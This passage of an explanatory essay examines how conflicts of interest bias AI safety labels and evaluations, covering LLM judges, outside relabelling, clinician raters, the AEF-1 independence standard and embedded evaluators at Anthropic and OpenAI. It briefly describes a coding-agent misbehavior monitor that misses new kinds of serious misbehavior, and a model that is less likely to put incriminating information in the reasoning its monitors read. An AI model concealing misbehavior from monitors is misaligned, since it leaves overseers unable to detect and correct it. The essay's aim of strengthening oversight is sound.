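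This saved work, but it also favored GPT-4o when the team later tested it as a judge. If the first labeler makes ten large mistakes and both models make four of the same ones, reviewers can correct the other six, but the four shared mistakes stay in the answer key and count as correct verdicts for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.76, the highest of any judge in the main comparison, while Llama Guard 3's was about zero. GPT-4o would probably have done well anyway, but the procedure makes its exact score less reliable.

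OpenAI used language models to grade GPT-5's responses against the company's own policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for misbehavior by coding agents. OpenAI took records of coding work inside the company, had GPT-5.5 continue them from partway through, and used the monitor to rate the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. The section on the monitor doesn't name the model behind it, although OpenAI names its own models as the judges in two related tests.

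OpenAI checked the monitor on 21 real transcripts that it had itself labelled severity 3. The monitor rated each one ten times and gave a 3 or higher in 97.6 percent of the ratings. On another 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline, the figure was 69 percent. OpenAI doesn't report how often the people who assigned these labels agreed with each other, so readers can't tell whether outsiders would have chosen the same severity.

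Rating each transcript ten times shows how consistent the monitor is but doesn't add new cases. Suppose a monitor always missed a kind of misbehavior that makes up a tenth of serious cases. The chance that a random set of 21 serious cases would include none of it is 0.9²¹, or about 11 percent.

A set of known cases also can't include misbehavior that nobody has noticed. To simulate this, OpenAI removed the description of each known category from the monitor's instructions and tested it again. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the severity 3 cases at least a 2, but it rated fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss most cases of a new kind of serious misbehavior. OpenAI said it was developing ways to send unusual cases with lower ratings to reviewers.

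These results are unflattering, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, so nothing here suggests that staff adjusted the labels to help the new model. A footnote in the same document raises a subtler concern. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. It left the lower score in the table, and its explanation may well be right.

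A developer that investigates only disappointing scores will make its model look better even if every correction is right. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 20 of 1,000 responses and wrongly passes another 20. The overall score is correct, but fixing only the wrongful failures raises it by 2 percentage points. Relabelling a random sample would catch both kinds of error.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. Part of the drop could therefore be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed, although OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better aligned. People could help settle this by labelling a sample of the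 unflagged tasks.

### Independent experts as a remedy

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products. Most of the authors work at Forum AI, which builds LLM judges based on the judgment of outside professionals. Its method has four main steps:

1. Senior experts assess the same AI responses and explain their reasoning in interviews.
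2. Forum AI's internal experts turn the interviews into written standards and revise them until outside experts can apply them consistently.
3. Other experts, mostly not involved in writing the standards, label a set of responses. A senior expert settles disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust the judge until its labels match the experts' labels as closely as possible. They can't change the standards to suit the judge.

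Forum AI tested the method on how AI models handle news. Two experts independently decided whether about 160 responses were politically neutral. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The judge's F1 against the final expert labels was 0.86. In a separate test of spotting poor sources, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for judges that the AI coding agents Claude Code and Codex built without expert help.

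That comparison may overstate the method's strength, because the coding agents had to invent their own standards and never saw the experts' labels. A fairer test would give an ordinary model the experts' written standards without further adjustment, to separate the effect of the standards from that of the calibration.

The method could still reduce a developer's influence, because people outside the company write the standards and check the judge. But Forum AI's plan allows for customer-specific tasks, and if the paying customer is the developer being evaluated, Forum AI is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors whom factories chose and paid. Forum AI also has an interest in the success of its own method. Like Scale AI, it keeps its test questions secret, which protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check the labels.

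Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might produce different labels, and that settling every disagreement hides real ambiguity. A panel for safety labels might need people from affected communities as well as specialists.

The judge may also not follow the experts' standards. Forum AI built its source judge with Anthropic's Claude Code and tested it on news, where the model's default tendencies may be weaker than they are on safety. Before using such a judge for safety labels, Forum AI could repeat Alloula and colleagues' test by having experts write a policy that differs from the usual one and checking whether the judge's verdicts change where they should.

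## Safeguards in the labelling process

A developer that keeps using its own employees as labelers can reduce how much their employment influences the labels, and can measure some of the influence that remains. The conflict of interest remains because the labelers still work for the company afterwards, but most of these safeguards are cheap compared with training a model.

### Hiding which model wrote a response

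Labellers who don't know which model or company produced a response can't favour their employer. The clinical trials described earlier are the main reason to expect this blinding to help. Blinding works only if the responses could have come from several sources. Staff who receive 2,000 responses a month before a launch will guess that they come from the new model, so the developer has to mix in responses from older models or competitors. If these make up half the total, labelling costs twice as much, unless the developer wanted those scores anyway.

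Someone also has to remove clues to which model wrote a response, such as the model's name, and style is much harder to remove than a name. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to recognize which model wrote a text. It stayed accurate when response length and format were controlled, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested a similar classifier on research abstracts that models had polished. It was right about 80 to 90 percent of the time with two possible models (chance is 50 percent) and about 60 percent of the time with four (chance is 25 percent).

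Staff are probably worse than a trained classifier at identifying which model wrote a response, though they may still recognize their own company's model. Rewriting every response in a neutral style would hide the source, but could also change what made the response unsafe. An easier precaution, as in the experiment proposed earlier, is to ask labelers to guess the source. The blinding has partly failed if staff choose correctly between two sources 130 times out of 200, since chance would give about 100.

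Blinding also can't remove a rater's tendency to score every model high or low. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses about mental health from four companies' models, without knowing which model had written each one. One psychiatrist gave a higher score than another in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in only 15 percent. On a five-point scale for how clearly the response explained the limits of an AI, their averages were 3.8 and 2.1. Neither psychiatrist saw the company names, so the names can't explain that gap.

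### Separating labelers from the launch

Labelers may hesitate to flag a response if their manager needs the model to launch on time. A developer can reduce this pressure by putting labelers in a different team, under a manager whose targets don't include the launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for red teaming, in which specialists outside the model's development team report their main findings to it.

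Separating labelers from the team that develops the model distances them from the people who know it best. A labeler who doesn't understand why a coding agent deleted a file can't simply ask an engineer who worked on it. A small company may not have enough people for two teams.

Having a separate team label the data addresses pressure from a manager, but both teams still hold shares that rise in value if the launch goes well. Separation also fails if both teams report to an executive who is impatient to launch, or if the labels pass through the development team before anyone else sees them. The company could prevent the last problem by sending the labels directly to whoever approves the launch.

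### Fixing the rules before the results

A developer that sees its results before settling the labelling rules can choose rules that make its model look safer. Suppose staff flag 80 of 2,000 responses as unsafe, and in another 40 the model changed the subject without refusing. If the policy doesn't cover changes of subject, the developer could report an unsafe-response rate of 4 percent by leaving those 40 out or 6 percent by counting them.

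The remedy is to write down the policy, the cutoff, the test prompts and the score needed for launch before anyone labels a response. Google DeepMind did at least part of this for child safety, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro met "required launch thresholds" drawn up by expert teams. But a threshold set in advance can still be lenient, and the model card doesn't give the thresholds, so readers can't tell how demanding they were.

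Rules fixed in advance will also turn out to have gaps. A developer shouldn't have to keep a bad rule just because it promised to. If it changes the rule, it can relabel the affected responses and publish both results. Tests also change between releases. Google DeepMind warns that improvements to its evaluations make new scores incomparable with those in earlier model cards. A developer can solve much of this problem by running the old model on the new test, though it must then label that model's responses too.

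### Keeping overruled and minority labels

In many labelling projects, a senior person can change a label, and only the final version is kept. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI checked the labels for its moderation filter. External annotators labelled the text, internal auditors relabelled some of it, and OpenAI scored the annotators against the auditors' labels. OpenAI also held regular meetings to review the two groups' disagreements and clarify the instructions. This probably made the labels more consistent, but the scoring assumes that the employee is right whenever an employee and an external annotator disagree.

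A record of overruled labels would let others check whether senior staff tend to change labels in the developer's favour. Suppose they change 50 of 2,000 labels, 40 from "unsafe" to "safe" and 10 the other way. The number of responses labelled unsafe falls by 30, which lowers the unsafe-response rate by 1.5 percentage points. The imbalance may be innocent, since inexperienced labellers often flag a response because of one alarming word, but a reviewer could use the record to find those 50 responses and read them first.

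Gemini's model card reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on an automated test of its responses to images. Google reviewed the flagged responses and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" false positives or "not egregious". A false positive is a safe response flagged by mistake, but a response that is "not egregious" may still break the policy. Google may be right about every case, but without separate counts readers can't tell how many were real violations. Reviewing only flagged responses also can't find the unsafe ones that the test missed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* repeats the sentence about the manual review, again without counts.

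Keeping the original labels takes little more than a database column and a line of explanation for each change. Company lawyers may object more than engineers, because a log of overruled warnings would be awkward in a lawsuit. The log also does not capture influence on labelers before they enter their first label. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) note in *CrowdWorkSheets* that crowdworkers tend to see the people who assign the work as better informed, and so try to guess what those people want when a case is ambiguous. If a labeler guesses correctly, the original label is already the one those people want, so the log shows no change.

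A developer can go further and publish every labeler's labels instead of only the majority or the average. Jafari and colleagues released theirs. One psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 for setting out the limits of an AI, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. The average of those two scores is 3, which neither psychiatrist gave. Anyone with the individual ratings can see this disagreement and recalculate the result using either psychiatrist's scores.

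A developer that publishes individual safety labels would only need to identify each labeler by number and mark whether they are staff. Colleagues may still recognize someone in a team of six, and labelers who expect others to see their labels may avoid unpopular ones. Readers can also learn little from individual labels if all the staff lean the same way, or if the developer doesn't release the responses that were labeled.

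### Having outsiders relabel a random sample

Relabelling by outsiders is the only one of these measures that can reveal a lean shared by the whole staff. It can also be fairly small. Suppose staff label 2,000 responses and flag 4 percent of them, or 80. The developer draws 400 of the 2,000 at random, and outsiders label them under the same policy without seeing the staff labels:

| | Outsiders: unsafe | Outsiders: safe | Total |
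|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: unsafe | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Staff: safe | 15 | 369 | 384 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The groups agree on 382 of the 400 responses, or 95.5 percent, which sounds reassuring. But the outsiders flagged 28 responses and the staff only 16. The 382 agreed responses cancel out, so the difference between the two rates depends only on the 18 disagreements:

difference = (15 − 3) / 400 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

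Another random sample of 400 would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error estimates how much the difference typically varies from sample to sample. With n responses, of which b were flagged only by outsiders and c only by staff, it is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(18 − 144/400) / 400 = 4.2 / 400 = 0.0105

The standard error is 1.05 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from 0.9 to 5.1 points. It excludes zero, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. If neither group were stricter, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

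Adding the difference to the staff's rate gives an adjusted rate of 4 + 3 = 7 percent, with an interval from about 4.9 to 9.1 percent. This estimates the rate the outsiders would have found if they had labelled all 2,000 responses, about 140 unsafe responses instead of the staff's 80. The developer should publish both rates and the interval.

Both groups should label the same responses. If the outsiders had labelled a separate set of 400 and found the same 7 percent, the standard error of the difference would have been about 1.6 points, and the interval would have included zero.

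The calculation shows that the groups' labels differ, but not which group is right. The outsiders may have been careless. When unsafe responses are rare, random mistakes mostly produce false alarms, because there are many more safe responses to mislabel. Suppose the staff's labels were all correct and the outsiders clicked the wrong button 3 percent of the time. They would wrongly flag about 12 of the 384 safe responses and miss at most one of the 16 unsafe ones. Those mistakes would produce nearly the whole gap even if neither group was biased.

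To settle this, reviewers who don't know which group gave which label have to reread the 18 disputed responses against the policy. Mixing in some undisputed responses would keep the reviewers from assuming every case is close. If 13 of the 15 responses flagged only by outsiders break the policy, the staff were too lenient. If only two do, the outsiders need more training.

Even then, the result can't separate the effect of employment from that of background. Staff may have missed the 13 because they work for the company, because they have seen so many attacks that they no longer notice mild ones, or because none of them knows the insult involved. Telling these causes apart would take an experiment like the one proposed earlier, but readers don't need to know the cause to judge how far to trust the 4 percent.

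At two minutes per response, one outsider would need about 13 hours to label 400 responses. Halving the interval would require four times as many responses. Very rare harms are a bigger problem. Markov and colleagues found that only 0.04 percent of the user prompts OpenAI sampled for its filter involved self-harm, so a random 400 would usually contain none. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked ten examples that annotators had flagged and ten that the filter considered likely violations. This finds more unsafe text, but only the kinds that the filter already detects, and a filter trained on staff labels may miss the same harms that the staff miss. A sensible design would combine a random sample with one chosen by another company's filter.

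The developer can also undermine the check by drawing several samples and reporting only the best one, or by choosing lenient outsiders. Publishing the sampling method beforehand prevents the selective reporting, but the choice of lenient outsiders is harder to prevent, as OpenAI's use of outside clinicians shows.

### OpenAI's clinicians

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had improved how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work by writing ideal responses, analyzing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving general advice.

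Psychiatrists and psychologists in the network reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Compared with GPT-4o, they found that the new GPT-5 model gave fewer undesired responses in all three areas:

| Area | Responses reviewed | Fewer undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this figure, which many developers leave out, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of responses the clinicians considered undesirable. If they considered half undesirable, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between about 0.42 and 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable,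 chance agreement would be 68 percent and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28.

The clinicians are outside experts with professional reputations of their own, so OpenAI's arrangement improves on staff labels alone. But OpenAI still made many of the choices that determine a score. It wrote the taxonomies that describe good and bad responses, though outside experts reviewed them, and it chose the test conversations, the models to compare and the results to publish. It doesn't report how it paid the clinicians, whether they knew which model had written a response, or whether those who wrote ideal responses also rated the new model. If they did, the model may have been trained to match the preferences of its own raters, as InstructGPT was with its contractors.

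The most striking scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came from language models, rather than clinicians, grading responses against OpenAI's own policies. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on the new mental health test and from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on the emotional reliance test. The improvements clinicians found look much smaller, but the two sets of results aren't comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests used the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. OpenAI could have made them comparable by asking clinicians to relabel a random sample of the automatically graded responses.

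OpenAI says it built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests usefully difficult, but it also favors the newer model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with no failures in common. On a test made of the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model would score 0 percent and the new one 100 percent. This effect probably does not explain all of OpenAI's gain, because OpenAI also estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines dropped by 65 percent or more in real conversations. That estimate also relied on OpenAI's own taxonomies.

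OpenAI then added both tests to its standard pre-launch safety review, according to its *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* for GPT-5.1. Because OpenAI created these tests before seeing later models' results, it is harder for the company to choose tests that make those models look good.

The choice of clinicians may matter as much as the choice of test. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of training and a detailed scoring guide, but the psychiatrists still disagreed widely. Only about 27 percent of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to people with ADHD.

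Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a coherent reason for their scores. One looked first for direct harm and was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Another gave high marks for setting out limits only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. If a score of 3 or more for setting out limits counted as a pass, the first psychiatrist would pass every response and the second at most 8 percent.

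A developer that hired only psychiatrists who rated leniently could publish an excellent score even if every label were independent and sincere. Hiring more experts wouldn't necessarily help. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. A developer should therefore explain how it chose its outside experts and publish separate results for those with clearly different standards.

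### What existing documentation asks about labelers

A developer could disclose who its labelers are by using one of several standard forms that researchers have proposed for describing datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) models its form on the sheets that accompany electronic components. *Data Cards* (2022) offers a template with a section on labelers. CrowdWorkSheets focuses on crowdwork, and Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) focuses on language data.

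| Form | Labelers' employment | Pay | Other financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Asks whether students, crowdworkers or contractors collected the data, and for whom | Asks how they were paid | Asks who funded the dataset, not about labelers' ties |
| Data Cards | Asks whether labelers were paid, volunteers, crowdworkers or from a vendor | Asks for the average cost per task | None in the section on labelers |
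| CrowdWorkSheets | Asks which platform supplied them | Asks how much, and by what standard | None |
| Data statements | Not in the list of labelers' characteristics | Asks how pay rates were set | Asks for "any potential conflicts of interest" |

None of the four forms has a question about whether labellers own shares in the company whose model they are judging. Data statements come closest because they include a direct question about conflicts. But that question doesn't mention employment or shares, so a developer could sincerely answer "none" when its own staff had labelled everything. Data statements also include a description of the people who wrote the labelling guidelines. Díaz and colleagues ask the most useful questions about positionality, such as whether the communities that a model could harm are represented among the labellers. They also ask how individual answers relate to the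 final labels.

A few sentences could fill the gap:

Ten employees labelled the 2,000 responses. All received fixed salaries, and nine held shares or options in the company. Four had also labelled training data for the same model. None of the ten reported to the product team.

The disclosure should state the basis of labellers' pay as well as the amount, because an hourly wage, a fee per item and a bonus for each successful attack create different incentives. Publishing exact shareholdings would invade employees' privacy, and a count of shareholders or a broad range of holdings is enough. Tech Policy Lab recommends the same approach for demographic details, reporting them for the whole group and using ranges if the group is small.

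Disclosure takes almost no effort, though a vendor's contract may forbid naming the vendor. The experiment with the jar of coins suggests that readers may discount the score too little even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure is more useful alongside a relabelled sample, which shows readers how often the new labels differ from the originals.

### Hazardous and confidential material

Disturbing content is a weak reason for developers to keep the worst responses from outside labellers, who already handle such material. OpenAI's external annotators labelled sexual, hateful and violent text for its filter, and Díaz and colleagues cite crowdworkers who had to transcribe conversations about trafficking children. Such workers often can't tell beforehand what a task will contain, and many have signed agreements that prevent them from talking about it, even to get support. The developer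 should give outsiders warnings, breaks and counselling, as it should its own staff.

The objection is stronger for weapons instructions and unreleased models, but part of the secrecy problem has a technical solution. In August 2026 Google tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential prompts from outside the company, with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the test ran inside a secure computing environment, where Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

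Unlike in medicine, "double-blind" here means that each side's secrets are protected. It doesn't hide the model's identity from the people who judge it. If a response contains working instructions for a weapon, a labeler or a language model still has to read and judge them.

For those responses, a developer could invite a few specialists with security clearance to read them on its premises, on computers that can't copy or send anything. This is slow and expensive. Few people qualify, so the specialists may know the company's staff well. Blacking out the dangerous details would allow more people to take part, but the label may depend on whether those details are correct.

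A developer can also exclude the most dangerous responses from the outside check and report how many it excluded. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 responses are too hazardous to share, and staff labelled 10 of them unsafe. Outsiders can still relabel a random sample of the other 1,900. If the other 90 hazardous responses were unsafe too, the overall unsafe rate would rise by 4.5 percentage points. That margin is large for a model with a reported rate of 4 percent, but its size is known, and the hazardous responses don't justify withholding the rest.

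## Outside evaluators: the AEF-1 standard, embedded assessors and the laws of 2026

A developer that asks outsiders to relabel a sample still chooses the outsiders, usually pays them and decides what to publish. In 2026 some leading developers went further and let outside organizations examine their models and safety practices from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. How much outside evaluation reduces the conflict of interest depends on who picks the evaluator, who pays, who sees the data, who assigns the labels and who can stop publication.

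### What AEF-1 requires

A pledge to use independent evaluators means little without a definition of "independent". The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organizations, tried to define the term in AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages published in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page.

Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the company whose model is being evaluated, did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator. A developer's own labelling team would plainly fail this requirement. It is less clear whether a large minority stake, such as Meta's 49 percent of Scale AI, counts as control.

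Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist lists some of them. Under item 3, the evaluator must disclose if the provider or one of its competitors owns equity in it, though this doesn't automatically disqualify the evaluator. Item 5 covers anyone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor.

In September 2026, the Forum added stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a company in an open letter signed by more than 100 people, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept any reward that depends on its findings. This would rule out the deal the Outlier worker described, who was paid only if the model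 "broke", but would still allow a company to pay a fixed fee.

These rules cover the evaluator's ties, not who produced the labels. An evaluator could meet all of them and still score a model against answers that the developer's own staff wrote.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

In the blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published in November, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the industry they propose to oversee. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, on the standard's gaps.

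His simplest objection is to the word "simultaneously". Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer from it can truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for example, considers interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.
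- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI among others. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.

The job talks are the most serious example, because a person hoping for an offer has a reason to please the company now, whereas a former employee may feel loyal to it or may have left because of a disagreement. But METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, even though the checklist didn't require it. METR also has a policy of disclosing any conflict it can't remove. The example shows a weakness in the checklist, not an attempt to hide the conflict. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that any of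 the three people changed a finding.

Another gap is that the control clause covers only the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without violating the clause. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still serve as an assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

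This conflict could make the labels too harsh or too lenient. A shareholder that competes with OpenAI might welcome a harsh report, while Goodfire might want to please OpenAI to keep the work. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. A similar rule would suit such cases by letting a Goodfire employee explain how a model works but not decide whether its responses are safe.

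AEF-1 also does not cover some family ties. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it, and no item on the checklist identifies the conflict of interest.

Bak-Coleman's other objections are harder to fix with a better form. An evaluator who needs access to a company's models next year may soften this year's report, even if no money changes hands. Donations create a similar problem indirectly. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that checked on those companies.

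The comparison is fair about trust, but it doesn't establish in which direction donors might bias the reports. A donor who owns AI shares may prefer reassuring reports, but many of the same donors give because they fear AI and may be more impressed by alarming ones. Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, not about anyone's intentions. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

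The people best able to evaluate these models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on former employees would exclude much of the expertise. Asking evaluators about their employment over the past four years and any current job talks would add perhaps two lines to the checklist without excluding anyone.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received desks and company equipment and could use internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

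Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Those examiners work for a regulator, so the bank can't choose them or send them away. But Anthropic invited METR, and no law requires it to do so again.

Money is less of a problem here. METR is funded by donations, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first large assessment. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. It therefore depends on Anthropic mainly for access, the kind of dependence that AEF-1 does least to address.

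The assessment, published on November 5, concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

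Much of that estimate came from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, which showed progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR deserves credit for publishing both figures, which show that even an evaluator with excellent access can get a different answer depending on whether it relies on the company's data.

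Redactions make an outside assessment harder for readers to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

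Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of British MPs, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

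METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company that could veto reports might well have blocked the second judgment.

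Redactions have varied widely between projects. METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from cases noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may have more to do with the subject than with Anthropic's attitude, since competitors want to know how a company speeds up its research.

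### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Each organization works within an agreed scope |
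| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Four assessors make it harder for one lenient organization to determine the public's view of OpenAI. But if each works on a different subject, none of them checks another's judgment. Two assessors who separately labelled the same 400 responses would reveal more about the labels than four who each examined a different risk.

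Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but they have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The two companies therefore differ less than a comparison based only on METR suggests.

Delaying a finding can matter as much as redacting it. If an assessor finds in March that a model gives dangerous advice and publishes in June, customers may have used the model for three months without knowing. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to allow the release of findings and evidence after only a time-limited redaction process. It would allow redactions only to protect critical interests: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from METR's report was broader, although the material it says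 it removed may well have qualified as intellectual property.

The Forum's rules also involve something of a conflict of interest. Transluce chairs the body that sets the standard and is one of the assessors that could be held to it, and several people who signed the letter run organizations that would benefit if companies embedded more evaluators. This is common, since accountants and doctors also write many of their own professional rules, but it is a good reason to take outside critics such as Bak-Coleman seriously.

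### Do the evaluators make their own labels?

METR's work at Anthropic was about the pace of research, so it did not test the company's safety labels. METR's review of the risk report examined Anthropic's reasoning and the data behind it. An outside evaluator can be independent and well informed without judging whether any response is safe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, writes in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that an outside assessment may confirm a company's evaluations or claims, or may add "robust methodological independence". These two kinds of assessment can give very different results when the labels are biased.

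Suppose a company tests a model with 5,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, its staff mark 50 responses unsafe, and it reports an unsafe-response rate of 1 percent. An evaluator who only counts the labels would confirm that figure. But suppose the staff had also marked 100 responses safe because the instructions in them were incomplete, even though those responses broke the policy. An evaluator who read and relabelled the responses would find a rate of 3 percent.

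Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. These assessments could include fresh labelling, and would need to include it to seriously test the 1 percent figure. But the developer still has the advantage of writing the claim. In this example, a company that claims only that its model rarely gives *complete* instructions for a cyberattack would pass.

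Evaluators who have access to the model can go further, because they can write their own prompts and judge the responses. The four companies in METR's pilot gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. For its mental health report, one of the first projects to use AEF-1, Transluce also evaluated models instead of reviewing a company's paperwork. Readers still need to know who or what assigned the labels, because the developer regains some influence over them if an outside evaluator uses the developer's own model as the judge.

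The Forum's conditions include letting evaluators report where their conclusions differ from those of the company's employees, which would be particularly useful for labels. After relabelling a sample, evaluators could publish how many responses only the staff flagged and how many only the evaluators flagged. A company can hardly call these counts trade secrets, even if it has good reason to keep the responses themselves private.

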